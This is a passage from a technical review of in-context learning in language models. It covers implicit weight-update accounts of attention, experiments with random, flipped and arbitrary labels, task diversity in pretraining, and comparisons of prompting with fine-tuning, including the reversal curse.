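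For example, suppose a single weight changes arbitrarily from 1 to 4 and then to 2. With a learning rate of 1, these changes are gradient steps on the losses $-3w$ and $2w$. Both losses are straight lines with no minimum, chosen afterward to give the right slopes, and neither measures an error.

The informative part of the result is therefore the form of the gradient, as Dherin and colleagues say. Each step is proportional to how much one more token changes the attention output, so a token that doesn't change the output produces no update. Showing that the steps also reduce a meaningful error requires either special weights, as in the one-step equivalence with least squares, or experiments.

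In one experiment, they pretrained a one-layer transformer on linear regression with two input variables. They then computed the implicit updates for a growing prompt and separately fine-tuned the MLP's weights on the same examples, one at a time. Both methods reduced the error on the query in a similar way, and their updates pointed in similar directions. This similarity is better evidence than the algebraic rewriting, which does not guarantee it. But the network had been trained on exactly this kind of problem, so the result does not carry over to language models, where Shen and colleagues found clear differences.

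In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which processes tokens one by one. The implicit updates from attention shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, while those from the recurrent network stayed erratic. They suggest that this is why standard recurrent networks are poor at in-context learning. Not all recurrent networks are poor at it, since LSTMs did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial language.

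### One patch for all queries

A single patch that worked for every query would be more useful, because a program could store it in place of the prompt. Dherin and colleagues approximate one by choosing $K$ sample queries and finding the matrix $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\Delta\, a_0^{(k)} - W\big(a_n^{(k)} - a_0^{(k)}\big)\big\|^2$$

For the two queries in the example above, the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ fits both exactly. It sends a third query with $a_0 = (1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$. If the context changes that query's attention output by $(0, 1)$, the right value is $(1, 2)$, and no single matrix fits all three. With many queries, the static patch usually can't fit every one exactly.

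*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) splits the static patch into a "thought vector" for the bias and a "thought matrix" for the weights. The best thought matrix is built from a sum of rank-one updates, so it can have a higher rank than the exact patch for any one query.

Dherin and colleagues built the static patch from 1 to 100 sample queries in a one-layer regression transformer, then tested it on 100 new queries. When built from only a few samples, the patch fitted them but did poorly on new queries. As the number of samples grew, the gap between sample and new queries narrowed, and the predictions approached those of the model with its full context. Regression is a favourable case because one set of coefficients answers every query, whereas a language model's prompt may affect different queries in less regular ways.

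Prompting would differ from fine-tuning on the demonstrations even if a static patch reproduced the prompt's effect perfectly. Least squares fits the patch to the model's behaviour with the prompt, including the model's mistakes, whereas fine-tuning raises the probability of the labels in the demonstrations.

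## Do demonstrations teach a new task or identify a known one?

A model that labels film reviews correctly after reading eight labelled ones may have used them in either of two ways. They may have indicated which of its existing skills to apply, or their labels may have taught it a rule it did not have. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning. In pure recognition, the prediction depends on the inputs and the labels in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

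$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Mao and colleagues instead distinguish learning a task from recognising one by whether the model was exposed to the label-generating function during pretraining. The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. For example, a model that follows reversed labels because its pretraining text contained similar reversals is learning the task by Pan and colleagues' definition but recognising it by Mao and colleagues'.

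### Three ways to change the labels

Most experiments change the labels in the demonstrations and check how the model's answers respond.

| Labels in the prompt | Pure recognition | Learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls towards chance |
| Flipped (positive reviews marked "negative") | The model keeps the usual labels | The model reverses its answers |
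| Arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1 | Accuracy stays at chance | Accuracy rises with more examples |

A Bayesian predictor can fall between these columns. Suppose it considers three tasks. Under ordinary labelling, each review has its usual label with probability 0.9. Under reversed labelling, which has a prior of one in a million, it has the opposite label with probability 0.9. Under random labelling, with a prior of one in ten thousand, both labels are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the usual label for a new review these probabilities:

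| Labels in the prompt | 8 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random (half of them right) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Flipped | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After 32 random labels, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to the labels carrying no information. But the usual label is still slightly more probable, at 0.5003 to 0.4997, so the predictor's top answer is as accurate as before. Stable accuracy under random labels is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores them. Reversed answers also don't prove that a model has learned a new rule, since this predictor gives them only because reversed labelling was one of its tasks from the start.

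### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of those datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They used each model in two ways, choosing a label by comparing either the probability of each label given the input or the probability of the input given each label.

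Demonstrations kept 92% to 100% of their benefit in three of four comparisons even when every label was wrong. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points. These averages combine datasets with different results. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score on a set of financial news by almost 14 points.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were about as bad as no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but that they do learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the kind of input, the set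 of labels and the format.

Kossen and colleagues disagreed with the first conclusion. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, using every number of demonstrations that fit in the context window, and measured the log-probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, random labels lowered the log-probability by 0.51 nats on SST-2, the film-review sentences, and by 0.80 nats on AG News. A drop of 0.51 nats cuts a probability by about 40%. Accuracy sometimes barely changed, as in the three-task example.

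Kossen and colleagues also point out that Min and colleagues used a fixed 16 demonstrations, although random labels have a larger effect when there are more demonstrations. Only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. On some datasets the models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

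### Arbitrary labels and unfamiliar tasks

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. For the arbitrary labels, they removed all task descriptions from the prompt and reassigned numbers, letters or symbols to the classes each time.

With random labels, accuracy stayed above chance and roughly constant across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.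 Small models therefore seem able to recognize a known task, but learning a new one seems to require a much larger model.

But a model may need to learn very little to use arbitrary labels. If it can tell from the reviews alone that the task concerns sentiment, it only has to work out whether 0 or 1 means "positive", which is one bit. Pan and colleagues accept that their models may be mapping the examples to concepts learned in pretraining, which they say could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

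A harder test by Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to identify who wrote each message, and no training text could have contained the rule for telling them apart. Every model except one small Falcon beat chance, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. The models learned something new from the demonstrations, although they presumably already knew that people differ in vocabulary and punctuation.

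*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) proposes that models can also combine simple tasks they already know. Models learned tasks in which the researchers had altered the responses, so the models were not just selecting a task from pretraining. The models did much worse when the researchers altered the prompts instead, which a general learning algorithm should have handled equally well. The paper identifies sequences of simple tasks that together produce the altered responses. For example, a model could handle flipped sentiment labels by judging the sentiment and then giving the opposite word.

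### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the usual labels, so accuracy below 50% meant the model was following the flipped labels. Averaged over the datasets, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and small models changed little. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same trend in other model families, with and without instruction tuning.

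Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models less likely to reverse their answers when the demonstrations flipped the labels. The tuned models' accuracy on flipped labels never fell clearly below 50%. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned one.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels, which forces a model to rely on the demonstrations. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. A model's response to flipped labels therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

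Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Their models, some with only 7 billion parameters, predicted flipped labels better than chance, but were less certain of them than of the usual labels. This gap levelled off instead of closing as the context filled with demonstrations. The Bayesian predictor in the example, by contrast, is as confident after 16 flipped labels as after 16 correct ones. Kossen and colleagues infer that preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect, though they could not test this beyond the models' context windows, which were short by current standards.

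In another test, the rule switched partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of usual and flipped labels, the models favoured whichever rule came last. A conventional learner should weight all the examples equally, but a predictor that allowed for rule changes would also favour recent ones.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer small models still have trouble with flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% right on SST-2 when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, it got 93.7% and 48.4%.

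Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels, partly because their semantic override rate was exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, so it would be zero for any model. Accuracy near 50% shows that the demonstrations moved the model about halfway toward the flipped labels. Accuracy was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, and the prompt still included an instruction to do the ordinary classification. Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations and no contrary instruction.

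State-space models, which carry a running memory forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, can also learn flipped labels on some tasks, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). Models with attention still gained the most from additional examples.

Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts in which all the labels are the same. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters labeled short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these descriptions was 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

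Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account because varied nonsense should be uninformative, but the nonsense words do indicate what kind of answer to expect. If ordinary labelling gives "foo" a probability of one in 100,000, and a task with nonsense answers gives it one in 1,000, then each "foo" demonstration multiplies the odds of the nonsense task by 100, and a Bayesian predictor would also soon stop answering "dog".

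Liu's measurements inside the networks suggest that working out the answer and choosing the label are partly separate steps. In Llama-3.2-1B, predictions read from the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, even when every demonstration said "cat", but later layers replaced this answer. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied attention outputs at three layers from a run with correct labels into a run with only "cat" labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels.

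*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that recognition and learning depend on different attention heads. The recognition heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' labels, and many of them are the same across datasets. The learning heads attend mostly to the query and vary more between datasets. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

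Evidence since 2022 has increasingly contradicted the view that labels hardly matter. Models use the pairing of inputs and labels, and they use it more when they are larger and have more examples, but their prior knowledge affects how easily they do so. The models in Krishna Kumar's and Liu's studies are far smaller than the strongest current ones, which may handle flipped labels much better.

Larger models have struggled with other kinds of new material. The 1,899 tasks in *CL-bench* (2026) require new knowledge from a supplied text, and the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models could not reliably use new patterns from a prompt. Open models sometimes encoded such patterns internally but failed to apply them. Neither result is specific to labelled examples,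 and newer models have replaced GPT-5.1.

### How many tasks pretraining must contain

Nobody can list all the tasks in web text, so experiments on language models can't settle whether a task is new. Small regression networks avoid this problem because they can be trained on a known, finite list of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setup, which Panwar and colleagues also used. Each of the paper's $M$ training tasks is a vector of eight weights, $w^{(i)}$, drawn from a normal distribution.

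The predictor restricted to this list has the lowest training loss. Its estimate of the weights is

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. For new tasks from the same normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression.

The earlier regression example had two demonstrations, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3. Their squared errors on the demonstrations add up to 2 and 10, so the slope of 1 gets a weight of 0.98. The weighted average slope is 1.04, which gives a prediction of 3.1 at $x = 3$, compared with 4.0 for ridge regression. If the true slope is 1.6, more examples bring ridge regression to the correct prediction of 4.8. The predictor limited to the two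 training slopes settles on 3.0, because 1 is the closer of the two to 1.6.

As in Panwar and colleagues' experiments, the networks behaved like the restricted predictor when trained on up to about 64 tasks and moved towards ridge regression when trained on more. Those trained on few tasks failed on new ones, as GINC networks did on new concepts. Networks trained on many tasks did much better than the restricted predictor on new tasks, but their training loss was slightly higher than it could have been.

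To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more data without adding tasks. More data brought the network closer to the restricted predictor below a threshold number of tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. For their standard network, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. At 16,384 tasks, the network had already received almost 8,000 sequences from each task, so it had ample opportunity to learn the list.

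More input variables and more or wider layers raised the threshold, while weight decay lowered it. These effects make sense if the network generalises when memorising the list is too difficult.

A predictor trained on more tasks needs more evidence to identify any one of them. In the experiment with quadratic functions in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, four examples were enough for the transformer trained only on the hidden two-dimensional family. On the same prompts, a network trained on the whole 21-dimensional family still had more than three times as much error after twenty examples as the first transformer had after four.

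### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Memorising the training tasks gives a lower training loss, yet networks sometimes generalise. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by treating pretraining itself as a choice between two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every task comes from the training list, while the generalising predictor assumes that tasks come from the broader distribution from which the researchers drew that list.

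They tested this on regression, classification and guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. For the urns, the memorising predictor averages over the urns used in training, while the generalising one counts the balls and applies a correction like the $(h+1)/(n+2)$ rule for coins. In all three settings, the networks' predictions were usually close to those of one of these two predictors.

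In simplified form, the preference for memorising after $N$ training sequences is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})} = N\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much memorising reduces the loss per sequence, and $\Delta C$ is how much complexity it adds, which grows with the length of the list. Early in training, the complexity term is larger, so the model favours the simpler predictor. As training continues, the reductions in loss add up until they outweigh the added complexity, and the model switches to memorising.

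Suppose that memorising 100 tasks adds 1,000 nats of complexity and saves 0.01 nats per sequence. The network should switch to memorising after 100,000 sequences. With 1,000 tasks, the complexity rises to 10,000 nats, but the saving per sequence shrinks, perhaps to 0.002, because a longer list of tasks more closely resembles the full distribution. The switch then comes after 5 million sequences, which is fifty times as many for ten times as many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this faster-than-proportional growth from their theory and found it in trained networks.

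The full version has three adjustable parameters and assumes that loss falls as a power law with the amount of data. It treats the network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its predictions matched the outputs of real networks almost perfectly, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting.

Under the simplified formula, a network trained for long enough always memorises if doing so lowers the loss at all. Raventós and colleagues instead found that longer training above the threshold moved networks further towards ridge regression, even in runs of 2 million steps with a smaller network. The switch to memorising may take even longer, or the network may be too small to store such a long list.

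### Why in-context learning can fade

The same trade-off can make in-context learning disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data whose labels could be predicted either from examples in the context or from associations stored in the weights. The networks first learned in context, then relied on the stored associations instead, while the training loss kept falling. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will keep its ability to learn in context. The result held for several network sizes and datasets.

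Whether a network learns from context depends on more than the number of tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, Chan and colleagues identified three properties of training data in 2022 that help a network do this, and natural language has all three. Items occur in bursts, as a person's name does within one article. The same item can have different labels in different places, and many classes are rare.

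*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2025) uses a simple theoretical model to show how a mix of common and rare items can make in-context learning appear and then fade during training. The network can store the labels of common items in its weights, but rare items appear too seldom for it to do this reliably, so the context is a better guide to their labels. With enough training, the network learns the rare items too, and the context loses its advantage. Web text contains so many rare names and words that a large language model may never reach this point, although nobody has shown that.

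*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* reports an experiment on Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, in which stored facts overrode the context. The prompt said that an invented person, Cxx1h, lived in the invented city Kjheergg, and asked where Cxx1h lived. The original model gave Kjheergg almost all the probability. After fine-tuning, the model gave Kjheergg only 16% and a different invented city 64%. For some other names, the fine-tuned model still followed the prompt.

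In some settings, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, often abruptly, which is known as grokking. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on the role of epistemic uncertainty for delayed generalization*, studied transformers that had to infer a linear rule in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, from examples in the prompt. They estimated epistemic uncertainty, here meaning uncertainty about the network's weights rather than about the task in the prompt. This uncertainty fell sharply just as the network began to generalise to new rules, so it could reveal the change without labelled test data. They warn against assuming that the same signal would work in larger models or on language.

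Grokking seems to reverse the order that Singh and colleagues observed, but the loss-complexity trade-off may allow for both. If memorising keeps the loss lower, the network should end up memorising. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, $\Delta L$ is zero and the network should end up with the simpler one, however long that takes to find. Qchohi and Rossi did not test this possible explanation.

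### One account with two priors

Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold, while Wurgaft and colleagues describe the same behaviour as Bayesian with a broader prior. As with the tests of Bayes' rule on language models, choosing a prior afterwards to fit the behaviour would not explain it.

Wurgaft and colleagues improve on that by predicting, from the number of tasks and the length of training, which prior a network will use. Their prediction about how quickly the switch between priors slows down could have turned out wrong.

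However, they also supplied both candidate priors, and the network never receives the broader one directly. The trade-off may explain why a network might arrive at it anyway. The average and spread of a long list of tasks are close to those of the distribution it came from. Among predictors too simple to store the list, one that matches this distribution should therefore have close to the lowest loss.

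For language models, nobody can calculate the two priors or measure the complexity of the alternatives. The best available evidence comes from changing the training. Symbol tuning makes arbitrary labels more common in the training data, and models then follow the prompt's labels more readily. We would expect an effect in this direction from a change of prior, but we can't use the account to predict how many flipped labels a particular model needs before it reverses its answers.

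## Given the same examples, does prompting or fine-tuning generalise better?

Someone with a few dozen examples of a task can put them in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them. Published comparisons differ on which works better on new inputs, largely because many of them changed other things along with the method. If one method is tested with a larger model or better settings, for example, its higher score is weak evidence that the method itself generalises better.

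### What a fair comparison needs

Prompting and fine-tuning should start from the same pretrained model and use the same examples. The experimenter should also tune each method's settings, such as the prompt format and the number of fine-tuning epochs (passes through the examples). The score must measure the same thing for both methods.

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, found that fine-tuning did better, but they compared different models. They adapted T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, to each of nine datasets using 20 to 70 examples. Their method keeps the original weights fixed and learns vectors that rescale the keys, the values and the activations inside each MLP. T0 reached 72.4% this way, while GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, reached 66.6% with the same number of examples in its prompt.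 However, T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on a large mixture of other tasks, and it scored 66.9% with no examples, about the same as GPT-3. Adding examples to T0's own prompt made it worse, so a comparison within T0 would also have favoured fine-tuning, though perhaps only because T0 is a poor in-context learner.

*Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) concluded the opposite, that prompting with well-chosen examples beats fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the paper used larger models for prompting than for fine-tuning. They also criticise studies that favoured prompting but fine-tuned for only one to five epochs. In their own experiments, the median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models.

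Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared both methods on the same seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each method 16 examples, in ten random draws. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, with examples from the RTE and MNLI datasets. For unfamiliar inputs they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on shared words. For instance, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

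On ordinary test pairs the two methods did about equally well. On HANS, fine-tuning had the following lead over prompting the same model, in percentage points:

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

For these figures, Mosbach and colleagues kept the version of each fine-tuned model that did best on ordinary pairs. Their conclusion that fine-tuning also generalises better at 30 billion parameters depends on instead keeping the version that did best on HANS. They found that 50 labelled HANS examples are enough to make this choice, but that is about three times the 16 examples used for training. Both methods also gave inconsistent results. With MNLI examples in its prompt, the largest model did well on HANS in only four of the ten draws.

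Earlier claims that prompting generalises better to unfamiliar inputs came partly from comparing GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model one five-hundredth of its size. That advantage disappeared when the comparison used matched models.

### The reversal curse

These experiments used labelled pairs, but people also fine-tune models on facts and expect them to draw simple conclusions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models often can't. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. In 30 of the facts the name always came before the description, and in another 30 it always came after. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to help the models learn that order can change. GPT-3's accuracy on new questions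 was:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when asked who matched the description. Larger models, a bigger dataset and a switch to Llama did not help.

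The failure to reverse a statement disappears when the statement is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 three worked demonstrations, then a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. But this control is much easier than the fine-tuning test, because the relevant fact comes directly before the question.

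Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the gradient depends on. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A. The update may change the network's representation of A to include information about B, but the loss does not favour adding information about A to the representation of B. The gradients of a question and its reversal therefore seem to have little in common, so training on one does little to improve performance on the other. When "A is B" is in the prompt, the keys and values for both A and B are available, so the model can use attention to retrieve either one from the other.

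*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B, so B is A" can mislead. For example, "Marie Curie was Polish" does not imply that any given Polish person is Marie Curie. A fair test of reversal needs a relation with a valid inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of".

### Invented facts in the prompt or in the weights

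Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the in-context side of the test harder by putting whole training sets in the prompt. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or gave it the same documents as context, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

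On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the model had to choose the right name from four. It was almost always right with the dataset in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 25%, so a failure to learn doesn't fully explain the fine-tuned model's score. Some of the other celebrities' names had followed descriptions in training, and the model preferred those names regardless of the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects both a failure to make the inference and this learned preference.

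The other datasets used nonsense words, so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining:

| Training data | Test | Advantage of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reversals | Clear, but smaller than for celebrities |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Conclusions from the premises | Large |
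| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Reversals and conclusions | Moderate |
| The same articles | Categories with only one known fact | Minimal |

For the articles, Lampinen and colleagues took real categories and properties and replaced their names with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", a model should conclude that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, probably because the model could infer the answer from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are birds" more likely even if the model can't reverse the original statement.

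The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category. If the only fact given about gruds is that they are abmes, a model has to infer everything else about gruds from the facts about abmes. Prompting hardly helped on these questions, so having all the facts in the context does not guarantee that a model will combine them.

The data were not perfectly matched. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one document in eight in the prompt, because long contexts made the model confuse facts. Many facts appeared in several documents, but the reduction put prompting at a disadvantage, and it still did better than fine-tuning. The nonsense words were another disadvantage, since replacing the celebrities' names with them considerably lowered prompting's accuracy. However, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model did worse with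 prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. Prompting's advantage may therefore require a capable model, and the study covers only one model family, now several generations old.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

If a model can draw these conclusions from a prompt, it can also write them down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues had the model do this in two ways. In one, it rephrased and reversed each sentence separately, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, it received the whole training set as context and listed the consequences of one document at a time. They then fine-tuned the model on the original documents and these additions.

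Fine-tuning on the expanded data came close to prompting on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests. It also improved answers to rephrased questions about facts that the original documents stated directly. The additions contain only information that the documents already implied, but they turn it into explicit training targets.

Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences helped further. When a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the repetition produces a small gradient and changes the weights little. Training on the two statements separately produces a full-sized update from each.

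The method works only for what the added inferences cover. According to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), it failed completely on new structures of knowledge. Using reinforcement learning to teach fine-tuned models to reason before answering helped on these, especially with multi-step questions, but prompting still worked best on strict reversals.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tried to teach models to act on instructions found in their training data. In one version, they first trained a model on the code of some functions together with examples of the functions being run, then on the code of new functions alone. Qwen3-14B learned to run a new function from its code about as well as it did from 100 worked examples, but less reliably than when the code was in the prompt. Earlier training can therefore change how much a model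 learns from a statement, which makes the reversal curse look less like a fixed limit of gradient descent.

### Learning a grammar from strings

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different ability and found that fine-tuning did better. They used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and six artificial languages. In one language, a symbol can expand into "1 2 3" or "3 1" with equal probability, and higher-level rules determine the order of such symbols. The models received strings of digits but never the rules. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 epochs, and prompts repeated the examples up to 16 times. The comparison used each method's best setting.

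Their test measures whether a model can tell valid strings from invalid ones. To make an invalid string, they changed, added or removed one token in a valid string and used a parser to confirm that the result broke the rules. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Average loss on valid strings alone does not measure how well a model tells valid strings from invalid ones. Suppose a prompted model has a loss of 1.0 on both kinds of string, while a fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.5 on valid strings and 2.0 on invalid ones. The prompted model predicts valid strings better, but only the fine-tuned model distinguishes them from invalid ones. Ghosh and colleagues go further and argue that losses from the two methods are not comparable, because the inputs and parameters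 differ. That seems too strong, since both methods assign probabilities to the same tokens. They similarly criticise the measure in Mosbach and colleagues' study, but that measure counted how often a model preferred the right label to the wrong one. Like comparing a model's losses on valid and invalid strings, this is a comparison within a single model.

In most models, fine-tuning did better than prompting with the same number of example strings, and its lead grew with the number of examples, but prompting came close in three models. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99, whatever its size. Results from prompting with up to 32 examples varied widely between model families, from an average of 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Newer or larger models were not always better. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral beat the 12-billion-parameter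 one.

The choice of symbols also affected prompting far more than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining. Prompting did worst with the rare tokens. A model has had little chance to learn useful keys and values for such tokens, which fine-tuning can correct but prompting can't.

Ghosh and colleagues correlated the losses from prompting and fine-tuning on the same test strings to compare what the two methods had learned. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. With few examples, both methods had high losses on the same strings, but their errors became less alike as they learned more of the language. This is further evidence against a close equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning.

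Neither prompting nor fine-tuning had an advantage on languages in which one to five grammar rules had changed, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. But this is a strange test of generalisation, because a perfect learner of the original language should reject strings that only the altered one allows. If the original allows "1 2 3" and the altered language has "1 3 2" in its place, nothing in the examples suggests that "1 3 2" is valid. The tie shows that both methods learned roughly the same language, but it doesn't help much in predicting how they would handle unfamiliar inputs that do have a right answer. On MNLI, where the unfamiliar inputs came from different genres of text, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres, in line with Mosbach and colleagues' results.

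### Deductions and patterns

The seemingly contradictory results of Lampinen and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues come from tasks that make different demands. In Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, the answer follows from one or two sentences. A prompted model can attend to those sentences while reading the question, whereas a fine-tuned model must already have stored them in a form that suits a question it has not seen. In Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, no single string states a rule, so the model has to combine weak evidence from many strings. The test and the training loss also reward almost exactly the same thing, a high probability for valid strings.

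An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues had mixed results. Models had to learn, from examples alone, a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions by invented rules, somewhat like taking a derivative. Prompting was better with few examples, but adding more barely changed its accuracy, while fine-tuning kept improving. This fits the idea that fine-tuning is better at extracting a pattern once there is enough data.

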